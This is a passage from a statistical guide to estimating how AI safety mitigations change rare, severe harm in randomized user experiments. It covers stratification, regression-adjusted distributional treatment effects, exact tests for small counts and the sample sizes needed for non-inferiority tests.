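An analyst who balances the arms within strata but ignores the strata in the analysis will usually overstate the uncertainty. The ordinary two-sample test of means calculates its standard error as if a separate coin flip assigned each user. That standard error includes the variation that arises when one arm gets more users from the risky strata by chance, which a balanced design has already removed.

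Bugni, Canay and Shaikh (2017), in *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization*, proved that the test is therefore conservative in large samples when every stratum has the same target share. At the 5% level, it gives a false alarm in fewer than 5% of experiments where the average effect is zero. The two main exceptions are simple randomization and strata that are unrelated to the outcome. A conservative test also misses more real effects, which is a serious problem for a developer looking for an increase in severe harm. In one of the paper's simulations, with 200 people, four strata and block randomization, the ordinary test gave a false alarm in 0.02% of runs and detected a real effect in 25%. With a corrected standard error, the figures were 5.5% and 86%.

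The correction replaces the usual standard error with √(V/n), where n is the number of users in both arms and V is the sum of three parts:

- variation within strata: Σ p(s) [σ₁²(s)/π + σ₀²(s)/(1 − π)]
- differences in the effect between strata: Σ p(s) [d₁(s) − d₀(s)]²
- leftover imbalance: Σ p(s) τ(s) [d₁(s)/π + d₀(s)/(1 − π)]²

Here p(s) is the stratum's share of users, σ₁²(s) and σ₀²(s) are the variances of the outcome in the stratum with and without the mitigation, and d₁(s) and d₀(s) are the differences between the stratum's mean and the overall mean in each arm. The factor τ(s) depends on the assignment scheme. It is π(1 − π) for simple randomization and zero for blocks and Efron's coin, so the third part is zero for those two. With equal arms, τ(s) is 1/12 for Wei's coin, a third of its value for simple randomization.

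The same formula works for a distributional treatment effect if the outcome is an indicator for a score of y or lower. The correction matters more when the strata predict this indicator better. For moderate or high harm in the flagged-user example, with equal arms and block randomization, it lowers the variance by less than 1%, because severe harm is rare even among flagged users.

Many analysts instead run a regression with an indicator for each stratum (strata fixed effects). The usual test from this regression is accurate when half the users in each stratum get the treatment but can be conservative otherwise. In a simulation with 70% treated, it detected a real effect in 25% of runs, compared with 43% after a similar correction. Bugni and colleagues recommend the corrected version over the corrected two-sample test because it was often more powerful in their simulations and less prone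 to false alarms.

When the target share differs between strata, the error can go the other way. Bugni, Canay and Shaikh (2018), in *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Multiple Treatments*, note that strata fixed effects may then fail to converge on the average effect. A regression that estimates a separate effect in each stratum and averages them by stratum size does converge on it, but its usual standard error can be too small because it leaves out the second part of V. The test then gives too many false alarms. A developer who oversamples flagged users and relies on standard software could therefore report an effect that doesn't exist.

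All these results are approximations for large samples. With 200 people in ten strata, some strata had as few as four people, and the corrected two-sample test under Efron's coin gave false alarms in up to 12.7% of simulation runs. The approximation may also be poor in a safety test with a million users if only a handful of them have severe cases. An alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the treatment labels within each stratum many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one. Under simple or block randomization, this test is valid at any sample size, but only for the hypothesis that the mitigation does not change the distribution of outcomes in any stratum.

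### Which strata could an AI developer use?

A good stratum groups users with a similar risk of severe harm. The following candidates are suggestions, not a description of what AI companies do.

Earlier policy flags are probably the best predictor, since they record past behavior of the kind the test is about. Account age also matters, because a new account has had little time to collect flags and may belong to a banned user who has returned under a new name, so new accounts need their own category. Language matters if safety training works less well in some languages than in others. The product matters because a coding tool and a companion app lead to different harms.

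Accounts that use the API, the interface that lets other companies build on a model, should at least form their own strata, and a separate test may be better. One API account may pass on messages from thousands of people, so its worst output in a month is hardly comparable to that of one person using a chat app.

Two flag categories, three account ages, 20 languages and four products combine to make 480 strata. At the rate in the running example, a test with 200,000 users would have about 400 cases of moderate or high harm, fewer than one per stratum on average. In *LSOS experiments*, a post about experiments at Google, Najmi (2016) suggests instead predicting each unit's probability of the event and using ranges of that probability as strata. A developer could train a model on older data to predict severe harm and divide users into perhaps five or ten levels of risk.

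Whatever goes into the strata must date from before the user's assignment. A flag raised during the test may look even more informative, but the mitigation can affect who gets one. Suppose a mitigation has no effect on the total number of severe cases but keeps 1,000 users from behavior that would have earned them a flag:

| Users per arm | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flag during test | 2,000 | 1,000 |
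| Severe cases among them | 180 (9%) | 150 (15%) |
| No flag during test | 98,000 | 99,000 |
| Severe cases among them | 20 (0.02%) | 50 (0.05%) |
| All severe cases | 200 | 200 |

Severe harm seems to rise in both groups although the total is the same. The 1,000 users who avoided a flag account for 30 severe cases, a rate of 3%. That is below the average for flagged users and above the average for unflagged users, so moving them from the flagged group to the unflagged group raises both rates. An analyst who stratified by this flag would report about 120 extra severe cases per 100,000 users when there were none. The same problem applies to session length, number of messages and anything else the mitigation could change.

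### Is it worth balancing the arms in advance?

Technology companies usually assign users by hashing. A hash function turns the user's identifier, together with a text string called a salt, into a number that looks random, and users with numbers in a certain range get the new version. Statistically, this amounts to simple randomization. Every server can compute a user's arm without consulting a list, and a returning user stays in the same arm. Efron's coin would require all the servers to share an up-to-date count for every stratum.

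The developer can still compare the arms within each stratum afterward and average the differences. *Exploring Stratification Strategies for Population‐ Versus Randomization‐Based Inference* calls this poststratification, as opposed to prestratification, which randomizes separately within each stratum. Najmi shows that when strata are large, this analysis removes practically all the random error from differences between strata, so balancing the arms beforehand can add almost nothing.

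Large tests also have little imbalance to remove. If 20,000 of 200,000 users have a flag and a hash splits them evenly, the treated arm will contain between about 9,860 and 10,140 of them in 95% of tests. Berger and colleagues likewise consider major imbalances less of a concern in large trials. For rare events, even perfect balance reduces variance only slightly.

Balancing in advance is more useful when a stratum is small or few of its users get the mitigation. Many online experiments begin by treating 1% of users. At that rate, a stratum of 300 users would have three treated users on average, but hashing would leave it with none about 5% of the time, while block randomization would guarantee three. Tests that assign whole companies rather than individuals have the same problem, because there may be only a few dozen companies and one may account for much of the traffic.

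*Stratified Sampling* (Madhusudanan, 2024) describes a shortcut for such cases from the experimentation company Statsig. The software tries 100 different salts and keeps the one with the best balance. In the company's own simulations, this cut the variance of the reported results by around 50%. But choosing among many random splits is a form of re-randomization, which Bugni and colleagues exclude from their results because its properties depend on the rule for accepting a split. The standard error above therefore does not automatically apply, and blocks would be a safer choice for a developer with a small test.

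For a large consumer product, the sensible default is to assign users by hashing and then stratify the analysis. The developer should specify the strata in the plan, along with the launch threshold, and fix each user's stratum at assignment. Berger and colleagues advise adjusting for the characteristics named in the plan whether or not the arms are balanced on them.

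## How is the effect at each severity level estimated?

When the test ends, the developer knows each user's arm (Wᵢ), stratum (Sᵢ) and severity score (Yᵢ), along with any other data it recorded before the test (Xᵢ). The simplest valid estimate of the DTE doesn't use Xᵢ. Byambadalai and colleagues derive that estimate and then use Xᵢ to make it more precise. They tried the method on simulated data and on the Mongolian loan experiment. Using it on AI safety mitigations is still a proposal, so the AI numbers below are invented.

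### Weighting the strata

The share of all users who would score y or lower in arm w is an average over the strata, weighted by their size:

F_w(y) = Σ p(s) F_w(y | s)

Here F_w(y | s) is the distribution function within stratum s. Because assignment within a stratum is random, the developer can replace F_w(y | s) with the share observed in that arm and stratum, and p(s), the stratum's share of all users, with n(s)/n:

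F̂_w(y) = Σ [n(s)/n] × [users in arm w and stratum s with a score of y or lower] / n_w(s)

The ratio n_w(s)/n(s) is the share of the stratum that ended up in arm w, or π̂_w(s). Substituting it gives a sum over individual users:

F̂_w(y) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{Wᵢ = w} 1{Yᵢ ≤ y} / π̂_w(Sᵢ)

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each user in arm w as 1/π̂_w users of the same stratum, so if a fifth of a stratum got the mitigation, each of its treated users counts five times. The estimated DTE is F̂₁(y) − F̂₀(y). For a PTE, the condition Yᵢ ≤ y becomes "Yᵢ is in the chosen range", and for an exceedance probability it becomes Yᵢ > y.

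Suppose a developer sorts users into two strata by predicted risk. Ordinary users are 90% of the total, and the mitigation lowers the share of them with a moderate or high score from 0.10% to 0.04%. Among the high-risk users, who are the other 10%, it raises that share from 1.10% to 1.64%. The overall rate is 200 per 100,000 in both arms, so the true effect at this threshold is zero.

Now suppose the developer is cautious and gives the new mitigation to 80% of ordinary users but only 20% of high-risk users. With 500,000 users in the test and no sampling error, the results are:

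| Group | Users | Moderate or high | Rate | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, treated | 360,000 | 144 | 0.04% | 1.25 | 180 |
| High-risk, treated | 10,000 | 164 | 1.64% | 5 | 820 |
| Ordinary, control | 90,000 | 90 | 0.10% | 5 | 450 |
| High-risk, control | 40,000 | 440 | 1.10% | 1.25 | 550 |

As in the earlier example with flagged users, unequal treatment shares make the raw comparison wrong. The treated arm has 308 cases among 370,000 users (83 per 100,000) and the control arm has 530 among 130,000 (408 per 100,000), so severe harm appears to have fallen by 80%. After weighting, each arm has 1,000 cases. Dividing by all 500,000 users gives 200 per 100,000 in both arms, so the estimated effect is zero.

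Weighting removes the bias, but the uneven assignment still makes the estimate less precise. In a real test of this size, the weighted effect would have a standard error of about 17 users per 100,000. If half of each stratum had received the mitigation, the standard error would be about 13, because 10,000 treated high-risk users would no longer have to represent 50,000. Matching that precision with the uneven assignment would take about 80% more users.

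The overall effect of zero is also an average of a 60% fall among ordinary users and a 49% rise among high-risk users. A developer who already has the strata should report both.

### A yes-or-no prediction at each threshold

Two users in the same stratum can still differ in risk, and the company may have recorded something that predicts the difference, such as how often each of them used the product. To exploit such data, Byambadalai and colleagues use distribution regression. It turns the score into a yes-or-no outcome at each threshold (is this user's score y or lower?) and trains a model to predict the answer:

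μ_w(y, s, x) = the probability that Y(w) ≤ y for a user in stratum s with data x

The five-level severity scale needs four such predictions, for y = 0, 1, 2 and 3. It doesn't need one for y = 4 because every score is 4 or lower. Any method that predicts probabilities can be used, including logistic regression, neural networks and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

This approach suits a severity scale because it uses only the order of the levels. The usual theory for quantile effects, by contrast, requires a continuous outcome. The standard error of an estimated quantile depends on how steeply the distribution function rises near it, and on a five-level scale the function is flat between levels and jumps at each one. *Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Byambadalai, Oka and Yasui, 2024) does not estimate quantile effects even for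 water consumption, because it is recorded in whole thousands of gallons.

In a simulation in their 2025 paper, Byambadalai and colleagues compared their method with a 2023 method that uses regression to estimate quantile effects more precisely. They measured how much each method changed the typical error of its own unadjusted estimate. With a discrete outcome and 1,000 people, their method reduced the error by 0.9% to 6.1%, depending on the part of the distribution. The quantile method increased the error at seven of the nine points, by up to 5.2%, and barely changed it at the other two.

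### Correcting the estimate with the predictions

The regression-adjusted estimate of F_w(y) is the average, over all users in both arms, of

Ψᵢ(y) = μ̂_w(y, Sᵢ, Xᵢ) + 1{Wᵢ = w} × [1{Yᵢ ≤ y} − μ̂_w(y, Sᵢ, Xᵢ)] / π̂_w(Sᵢ)

The first term is the model's prediction for user i in arm w, whichever arm the user was in. If the model were perfect, the average of these predictions would be enough. The second term corrects the model's errors. For users in arm w, it is the actual outcome minus the prediction, with the same weight as before. For other users, it is zero because we don't observe their outcome in that arm. The adjusted DTE is the difference between the two arms' averages.

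Collecting the predictions together gives a more intuitive version:

adjusted estimate = unadjusted estimate − (weighted average prediction in arm w − average prediction for all users)

The part in parentheses measures how much the average predicted risk of the users in arm w differs, by chance, from that of all users in the stratum. Suppose a stratum has 100,000 users, half of them treated, and 5,000 have an earlier policy violation. The model predicts that, with the mitigation, 2% of these 5,000 users and 0.1% of the others will have a moderate or high score, which averages to 195 per 100,000. By chance, the treated arm received 2,550 of the users with a violation instead of 2,500, so its average prediction is 196.9. If 102 treated users have a moderate or high score, the unadjusted estimate is 204 per 100,000, and subtracting the difference of 1.9 gives an adjusted estimate of 202.1.

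That correction is tiny compared with the standard error of the treated arm's rate, which is about 20 per 100,000. Most of the random error comes from which users happen to suffer severe harm, and the model cannot predict that.

### Why a bad model does little damage

Suppose the model's prediction is too high by δ for a group of users. The first term of Ψᵢ rises by δ for each of them, and the second falls by δ/π̂_w for those in arm w. Because arm w contains a share π_w of the group on average, the two changes cancel on average. Byambadalai and colleagues (2024) express this as a derivative. The expected value of the estimating equation changes with the prediction at a rate of −E[1{W = w}]/π_w + 1, which is zero. Econometricians call this property Neyman orthogonality. For predictions fixed before the test, the cancellation holds for errors of any size, so a poor model makes the estimate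 less precise but doesn't bias it.

In practice, the model learns from the test itself, and this creates another danger. A flexible model can memorize its training data. It would then "predict" every severe case in arm w perfectly, the correction term would be zero for everybody, and the estimate would depend entirely on the model's guesses about users it had never seen. Cross-fitting prevents this by never letting a model make predictions for the users it learned from. The full procedure, which the 2025 paper gives as Algorithm 1, is as follows:

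1. Split the users at random into several folds of about equal size.
2. Choose a threshold, an arm, a stratum and a fold. Train a model on the users in that arm and stratum who are outside the fold.
3. Use the model to make predictions for all the stratum's users inside the fold, including those in the other arm.
4. Repeat for every combination of threshold, arm, stratum and fold.
5. Calculate the average of Ψᵢ(y) for each arm and threshold, and subtract the control arm's average from the treated arm's.

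With four thresholds, two arms, ten strata and five folds, this means training 400 models. A free Python library, dte-adj, implements the method.

### How much precision is there to gain?

Byambadalai and colleagues prove that, as the number of users n grows, the error of the adjusted estimate multiplied by √n approaches a Gaussian process. At any one threshold, the error is then approximately normal with variance Ω(y)/n, and the errors at different thresholds are correlated in a way that the theory also describes. With two arms, the variance simplifies to

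Ω(y) = E[ v₁/π₁ + v₀/π₀ + (μ₁ − μ₀ − DTE(y))² ]

where v_w = μ_w(1 − μ_w) is the uncertainty that remains about a user's yes-or-no outcome after the prediction. The last part reflects differences in the effect between users. The formula is the same for simple randomization, blocks and biased coins, which supports the advice to assign users by hashing and stratify afterward.

Ω(y) is also the semiparametric efficiency bound, which means that no well-behaved estimator using the same data can have a lower variance in large samples. The adjusted estimator reaches this bound only if its predictions approach the true probabilities as the test grows. With the true probabilities, its large-sample variance is never higher than the unadjusted estimator's.

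The preprint's formula has two slips in the last part of Ω(y), which is split into variation within strata and between strata. First, the preprint defines the between-strata term as ζ but calls it ξ in the theorem. The two symbols mean the same thing, since the proofs in the appendix use ζ throughout. Second, the preprint squares this term without first subtracting the overall DTE, which makes the variance too large by DTE(y)². *Beyond the Average* (Byambadalai, Hirata and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to tests with imperfect compliance, does subtract it. The difference hardly matters for rare harm. In the running example, it inflates the standard error by less than 0.1% even at level 0, where the DTE is largest.

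The 2024 paper by Byambadalai and colleagues gives a formula for the gain from adjustment. For one arm that received a share π of the users, it reduces the variance of the estimated F(y) by

[(1 − π)/π] × Var(μ(X)) / n

The adjustment therefore helps only to the extent that the predictions differ between users. If the arms are equal in size and the predictions are similar in both, the variance of the DTE estimate falls by the percentage of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain.

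For a rare outcome, that share is usually small. It roughly equals the average risk that an accurate model predicts for the users who later have the outcome. In the policy violation example, one group has twenty times the risk of the other, but the future severe cases have an average predicted risk of only 1.1%. After subtracting the base rate of 0.2%, the model explains 0.9% of the variance and shortens the confidence interval by less than half a percent. To shorten it by 10%, the model would have to predict an average risk of about 19% for future severe cases. Pre-test records will seldom identify them that well, unless a small group of repeat offenders causes most of the harm.

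### Pointwise and uniform confidence bands

The multiplier bootstrap estimates the uncertainty at all thresholds together, and it needs no retraining of the models. It works like this for the DTE:

1. For each user and threshold, calculate a contribution: Ψᵢ(y) for the treated arm, minus Ψᵢ(y) for the control arm, minus the estimated DTE.
2. Draw a random multiplier for each user, with mean 0 and variance 1, and use it at every threshold. The average of multiplier times contribution is one simulated error for each threshold.
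3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the simulated errors at a threshold gives its standard error.

For the unadjusted estimate, the analyst should use the observed share in each arm and stratum as the "prediction". This leaves the estimate unchanged but stops the bootstrap from counting differences between strata that the weighting has already removed.

A pointwise 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate at each threshold. It contains the true effect 95% of the time at any single threshold, but with four thresholds, the chance that at least one interval misses the true effect can be as high as 19%. A uniform 95% band contains the true effects at all thresholds at once 95% of the time. To build it, the analyst finds the largest simulated error across the thresholds in each repetition, measured in standard errors, and takes the value that only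 5% of the repetitions exceed. This value, which is at most about 2.5 for four thresholds, replaces 1.96.

The choice between pointwise intervals and a uniform band depends on the claim. If the written plan names one threshold for the launch decision, a pointwise interval at that threshold is correct. A developer who scans all the thresholds for an unexpected rise in harm needs the uniform band. A developer can use pointwise intervals to claim that harm fell at every threshold, because that claim requires all of them to exclude zero.

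### Simulated evidence

Byambadalai and colleagues simulated experiments with four strata and 20 pre-test variables, only five of which affected the outcome. They measured the typical size of an estimate's error (the root mean squared error, or RMSE) at the 10th to 90th percentiles of the outcome. Adjustment with gradient boosting reduced the RMSE by up to 50% and did better than linear regression at every point. With 1,000 people, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in about 95% of runs without adjustment, 96% to 97% with linear regression and 97% to 99% with gradient boosting. The adjusted intervals were therefore wider than necessary, which is safer than being too narrow.

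A second simulation is more relevant to a severity scale because its outcomes are small whole numbers. With 1,000 people, neither adjustment reduced the error at the highest values, but with 10,000 people, both reduced it at every value.

A developer can learn little about severe harm from these results. At the 90th percentile, 10% of people are above the threshold, compared with 0.2% for moderate or high harm in the running example. The simulated outcomes were also far more predictable than a rare event is likely to be.

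### One network for all thresholds

Training a separate model for each threshold works worst in the tail. *Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects with Multi-Task Neural Networks* (Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2025) explains why: at the 90th percentile, 90% of the training examples have the same label, so the model has few examples of the other label to learn from. The number of models also grows with the number of thresholds, which takes a lot of computation with millions of users.

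They use a single neural network to predict the chance of scoring at or below each threshold. All thresholds share the network's early layers, so what it learns from common outcomes can help it predict rare ones. The last hidden layer produces one non-negative number per threshold, and the network adds these up from the lowest threshold to the highest, then converts the running totals to probabilities. The predicted chance of scoring y or lower can therefore never fall as y rises. Separate models for each threshold may predict that a user is more likely to exceed level 3 than level 2, which is impossible.

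In simulations with 1,000 people, this network cut the unadjusted estimate's mean squared error by 50% to 65%, while linear regression and separate networks cut it by 12% to 50%. The advantage was especially large at the 5th and 95th percentiles, the most extreme points in the simulation. The single network took about 80% less time than separate ones. Most of the gain in accuracy came from learning the thresholds together, and the rule against falling probabilities added a little more.

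Learning about severe harm from milder harm will help if the same kinds of users suffer both. If mild harm comes mostly from clumsy questions and severe harm from a few determined attackers, the shared layers will mostly reflect the clumsy questions. Hirata and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits may be modest with few thresholds, and a severity scale has only four. Their version assumes simple randomization without strata.

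### Gains in real experiments

Four experiments show what adjustment achieves outside simulations. The main 2025 paper analyzes the Mongolian experiment with group loans. In *Beyond the Average*, Byambadalai and colleagues reanalyze a health insurance lottery in Oregon. Hirata and colleagues applied their single network to the other two experiments. One sent households in Georgia messages comparing their water use with other people's, and the other tested promotions at the top of the app for ABEMA, a Japanese video platform.

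| Experiment | People or households | Outcome | Reduction in standard error of the distributional effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group loans, Mongolia | 611 | Business revenue | 1–13% |
| Health insurance, Oregon | 17,021 | Emergency department visits | 0.5–15% |
| Water messages, Georgia | 78,500 | Water consumption | 0–30% |
| Promotions, ABEMA | 4,311,905 | Minutes watched | 0–16% |

The 16% reduction at ABEMA improves precision as much as adding 42% more users would, with no added burden on the people in the test. The gains were largest for water, where the researchers knew each household's consumption for the previous 12 months, which predicts future consumption very well. They did not rise steadily with the size of the experiment. In the 2024 analysis of the same water data, Byambadalai and colleagues found that fewer households used between 70,000 and 80,000 gallons, a result that was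 statistically significant only with adjustment.

ABEMA is the closest of the four to an AI product, since most of its users never watched the promoted program. The promotion increased average viewing by 5.9%, and the distributional estimates showed that this came mainly from people who watched briefly. In the water experiment, the single network's advantage over separate models was largest above 100,000 gallons, a level that fewer than 5% of households exceeded. That is encouraging for estimating effects in the tail, though 5% is still 25 times the rate of moderate or high harm in the running example.

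The Mongolian result, the 10-point fall in the share of people without business revenue, needs more caution than its standard error of 4.6 points suggests. The estimate is 2.2 standard errors from zero, so a pointwise interval excludes zero. But Byambadalai and colleagues examined 21 revenue levels, and a uniform band over all of them would probably include zero. Adjustment reduced the standard error of this estimate by about 10%, which they credit with making the effect significant, but it did not consistently reduce the standard errors of the PTEs at different revenue levels.

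A more serious problem is that the experiment assigned loans by village, not by person. *Group Lending or Individual Lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) reports that about 30 women signed up in each of 40 villages, and that randomization within provinces assigned 15 villages to group loans, 15 to individual loans and 10 to no loans. The comparison of group loans with no loans therefore includes 25 randomly assigned villages. Byambadalai and colleagues mention the assignment by village, but they model the 611 people as independent draws and describe no correction for clustering.

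People in the same village share a local economy and weather, so their revenues tend to move together. A sample of 611 people clustered in villages therefore provides less information than 611 unrelated people. The standard formula for clustered samples multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per village (about 24) and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A correlation of just 0.01 would raise the standard error to 5.1 points, and the effect would no longer be significant. The direction of the finding is still plausible, because Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2015) already found in *The Impacts of Microfinance* that group loans increased female entrepreneurship.

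An AI developer who assigns whole companies or schools to a mitigation would face the same problem. The developer could draw one bootstrap multiplier per company instead of one per user. The standard errors would then reflect the number of companies, but the correction is still rough when there are only a few dozen.

### When a group has almost no severe cases

Algorithm 1 trains its models separately within each combination of arm and stratum, and severe harm may be too rare for that. At the running example's rates, a test with 200,000 users in ten equal strata would have about 50 users at level 4, or about two per stratum in the control arm and three in the treated arm. About one stratum in seven would have no control users at level 4. Cross-fitting then removes some of the level 4 cases from each model's training data.

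If the software runs, a model trained on data with no severe cases will predict zero risk for everyone. This is harmless because a prediction that is the same for a whole stratum cancels out of the formula, leaving the unadjusted estimate.

Having one or two severe cases in the training data can make the adjustment worse than having none. Suppose the only severe case is a new user who writes in Portuguese, and a flexible model predicts a 10% risk for all such users. In a stratum of 20,000 users, half of them treated, 200 users receive this prediction, and by chance 110 of them are in the treated arm. The adjustment then lowers the treated arm's estimated rate of severe harm in that stratum by 10 per 100,000, only because the one severe case happened to involve a new user writing in Portuguese. Neyman orthogonality ensures that such errors average out over many tests, but the developer runs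 only one, and its estimate is noisier than it would be without adjustment.

The standard error can also be misleading. If a group has no severe cases, its estimated variance is zero, so it adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty, even though its true rate is surely not zero. The bootstrap cannot fix this because it only reweights the users in the data. Unequal assignment makes this problem worse. If 1% of a stratum gets the mitigation, each severe case among its treated users counts as 100.

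Byambadalai and colleagues acknowledge that adjustment becomes harder with many strata and a modest sample. One option is for a developer to train a single model for all strata, with the stratum as an input. This departs from Algorithm 1 but should be acceptable, because the theory's main condition concerns the predictions' accuracy. Where the data exist, a better option is to train a risk model on severe cases from before the test. This model can draw on months of records, and its predictions cannot bias the estimate because they are fixed in advance.

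The unadjusted, stratum-weighted estimate with a few large strata is the sensible default for the highest severity level. Adjustment is more likely to help at the lower thresholds, where there are many cases. The written plan should specify which estimate the developer will use at each threshold.

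## How large must the test be to detect a change in rare harm?

In the running example, a test with about 5,100 users per arm would usually detect the fall in the mean score. Detecting the rise in level 4 harm, from 20 to 30 users per 100,000, takes about 392,000 users per arm, or 77 times as many. The smaller test would have about one level 4 case in the control arm and one or two in the treated arm, so it would almost certainly miss the increase.

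The calculations below use the invented rates from the example. They assume that users are independent, that each user counts once however many conversations they have, and that the judge makes no errors.

### From the standard error to a sample size

Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of users with severe harm in the control and treated arms, with n users in each. The estimated difference has a standard error of

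√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect. In 80% of tests, the estimate falls short of the true difference by no more than 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 (before rounding) gives 7.85, and solving for n gives

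n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For level 4, the term in brackets is 0.0005 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so n is about 392,000. For the mean, the term in brackets contains the variances of the scores in the two arms (0.054 and 0.038), and the difference is 0.0119.

| Outcome | Control | Treated | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.0302 | 0.0183 | 5,100 |
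| Any harm, per 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Low or worse, per 100,000 | 800 | 500 | 11,300 |
| High, per 100,000 | 20 | 30 | 392,000 |

For rare harm, what matters is the number of cases. If the mitigation multiplies the rate by r, the control arm needs about 7.85(1 + r)/(r − 1)² cases, whatever the rate is. At a control rate of 20 per 100,000, this implies:

| True change in level 4 harm | Control cases needed | Users needed per arm |
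|---|---|---|
| Halves | 47 | 235,000 |
| Rises by 10% | 1,650 | 8.2 million |
| Rises by 25% | 283 | 1.4 million |
| Rises by 50% | 78 | 392,000 |
| Doubles | 24 | 118,000 |

If level 4 harm were ten times rarer, the test would need the same number of cases but ten times as many users.

With 100,000 users per arm, the standard error is 7.1 per 100,000, so the expected z-score (the effect divided by its standard error) is 1.4. The test would detect the 50% rise 29% of the time. An estimate must exceed 13.9 per 100,000 to be statistically significant, so any increase the test detected would appear at least 39% larger than the true increase of 10 per 100,000.

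A cautious developer may want to expose only 1% of users to a new mitigation. The control arm is then so large that its harm rate has almost no sampling error, and 237,000 treated users are enough. But the test needs 23.7 million users in total, compared with 784,000 for equal arms.

### Exact tests for small counts

The formula treats the estimated difference as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when an arm has only a few cases. Counts can't be negative, their distribution is lopsided when the expected number is small, and an arm with no cases has an estimated standard error of zero.

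The usual alternative treats the number of severe cases in each arm as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, describe the conditional test, which dates from 1940. If the arms are equal in size and the mitigation has no effect, each severe case is equally likely to come from either arm. Given k cases in total, the number in the treated arm then follows the same distribution as heads in k tosses of a fair coin. The chance of k₁ or more treated cases is

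P = Σ C(k, i) (1/2)ᵏ, summed from i = k₁ to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of k. Doubling the smaller of the two one-sided probabilities gives a two-sided p-value. For 30 treated and 20 control cases, the p-value is 0.20, compared with 0.16 from the normal approximation. With 50 cases in total, the result becomes significant only at 33 against 17, when the treated arm has almost twice as many.

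The conditional test never exceeds its stated false alarm rate, but its actual rate is usually lower because counts are whole numbers. With 50 cases and a stated rate of 5%, the actual rate is 3.3%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose the E-test, which is less conservative. It estimates a common rate from both arms, then calculates how often two Poisson counts with that rate would differ by at least as many standard errors as the observed counts. For 30 against 20 cases, the p-value is about 0.16. The gain is largest for very small counts. When one clover sample had no weed seeds and another had three, the p-value was 0.25 with the conditional test and 0.09 with the E-test. In one of their examples with about as many expected events as the running example, the E-test needed 155 observations per group and the conditional test needed 161.

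Even with exact tests, whether a result is significant can depend on how the test defines "at least as extreme." Fay (2026), in *exactci*, the guide to a statistical software package, compares 2 events among 17,877 units with 10 among 20,000. A standard function in the programming language R gives a significant p-value of 0.042, but its 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rates includes 1, which indicates no significant difference. The p-value and the interval disagree because the function uses a different definition for each. Doubling the smaller one-sided p-value gives 0.061, which agrees with the interval. A developer should specify the method in the written plan, since a handful of severe cases can easily produce a borderline result like this.

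*Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) reports that sample sizes based on the exact test guarantee the desired power but are larger than necessary, while the normal approximation gives smaller sizes that may leave power slightly below the target. In the running example, a standard correction for whole-number counts raises the requirement from 392,000 to about 412,000 users per arm.

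### When no severe case occurs

A small pilot may have no level 4 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons whose operations have so far had no complications.

If none of 10,000 treated users has a level 4 case, the upper limit on the rate is 30 per 100,000. This equals the treated arm's rate in the running example, so the pilot cannot rule out a 50% increase over the control rate of 20 per 100,000. Lowering the limit to the control rate would require 15,000 treated users without a case.

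The rule also applies within subgroups, where the limits are much higher. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved side effect than the true one. For a language with 2,000 treated users and no cases, the limit is 150 per 100,000. The limit is this high because the developer has so little data, and it does not imply that these users are at high risk.

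A developer also should not compare this limit with an ordinary estimate from the control arm. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that mixing the two methods makes comparisons between interventions incoherent. The conditional test needs no special rule when one arm has no cases, but the other arm must then have at least six for a two-sided p-value below 5%.

A count of zero may also reflect poor detection. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, how many people they studied and for how long. If the judge can't recognize a severe output, finding no cases among even millions of users is weak evidence that severe outputs are rare.

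### A non-significant result is not evidence of safety

Suppose the test with 100,000 users per arm finds the expected 20 cases without the mitigation and 30 with it. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −4 to +24 per 100,000, so the data are compatible with anything from a small reduction in severe harm to more than a doubling. A developer who reported that the mitigation "had no effect on severe harm" would be claiming more than the data support.

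Halsey's *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025) explains that an ordinary p-value can be evidence only against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it. Low power makes this problem worse, but *Replication of null results* notes that even a test with 80% power has a one-in-five chance of missing the effect it was designed to detect. Both papers recommend equivalence tests, which assess whether the effect is too small to matter.

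A safety test needs only one side of this, called a non-inferiority test. The developer chooses a margin, the largest increase in severe harm it would tolerate, and starts from the assumption that the true increase is at least that large. It can reject this assumption if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below the margin. If the mitigation truly has no effect on level 4 harm, the test needs these numbers of users for an 80% chance of success:

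| Margin, extra cases per 100,000 | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 314,000 |
| 5 | 1.3 million |
| 2 | 7.8 million |

The margin needs an ethical justification as well as a statistical one. For a product with 100 million users, a margin of 10 per 100,000 means accepting up to 10,000 more people with a high-severity output in each test period. It would be wrong to set the margin at whatever the available sample can rule out.

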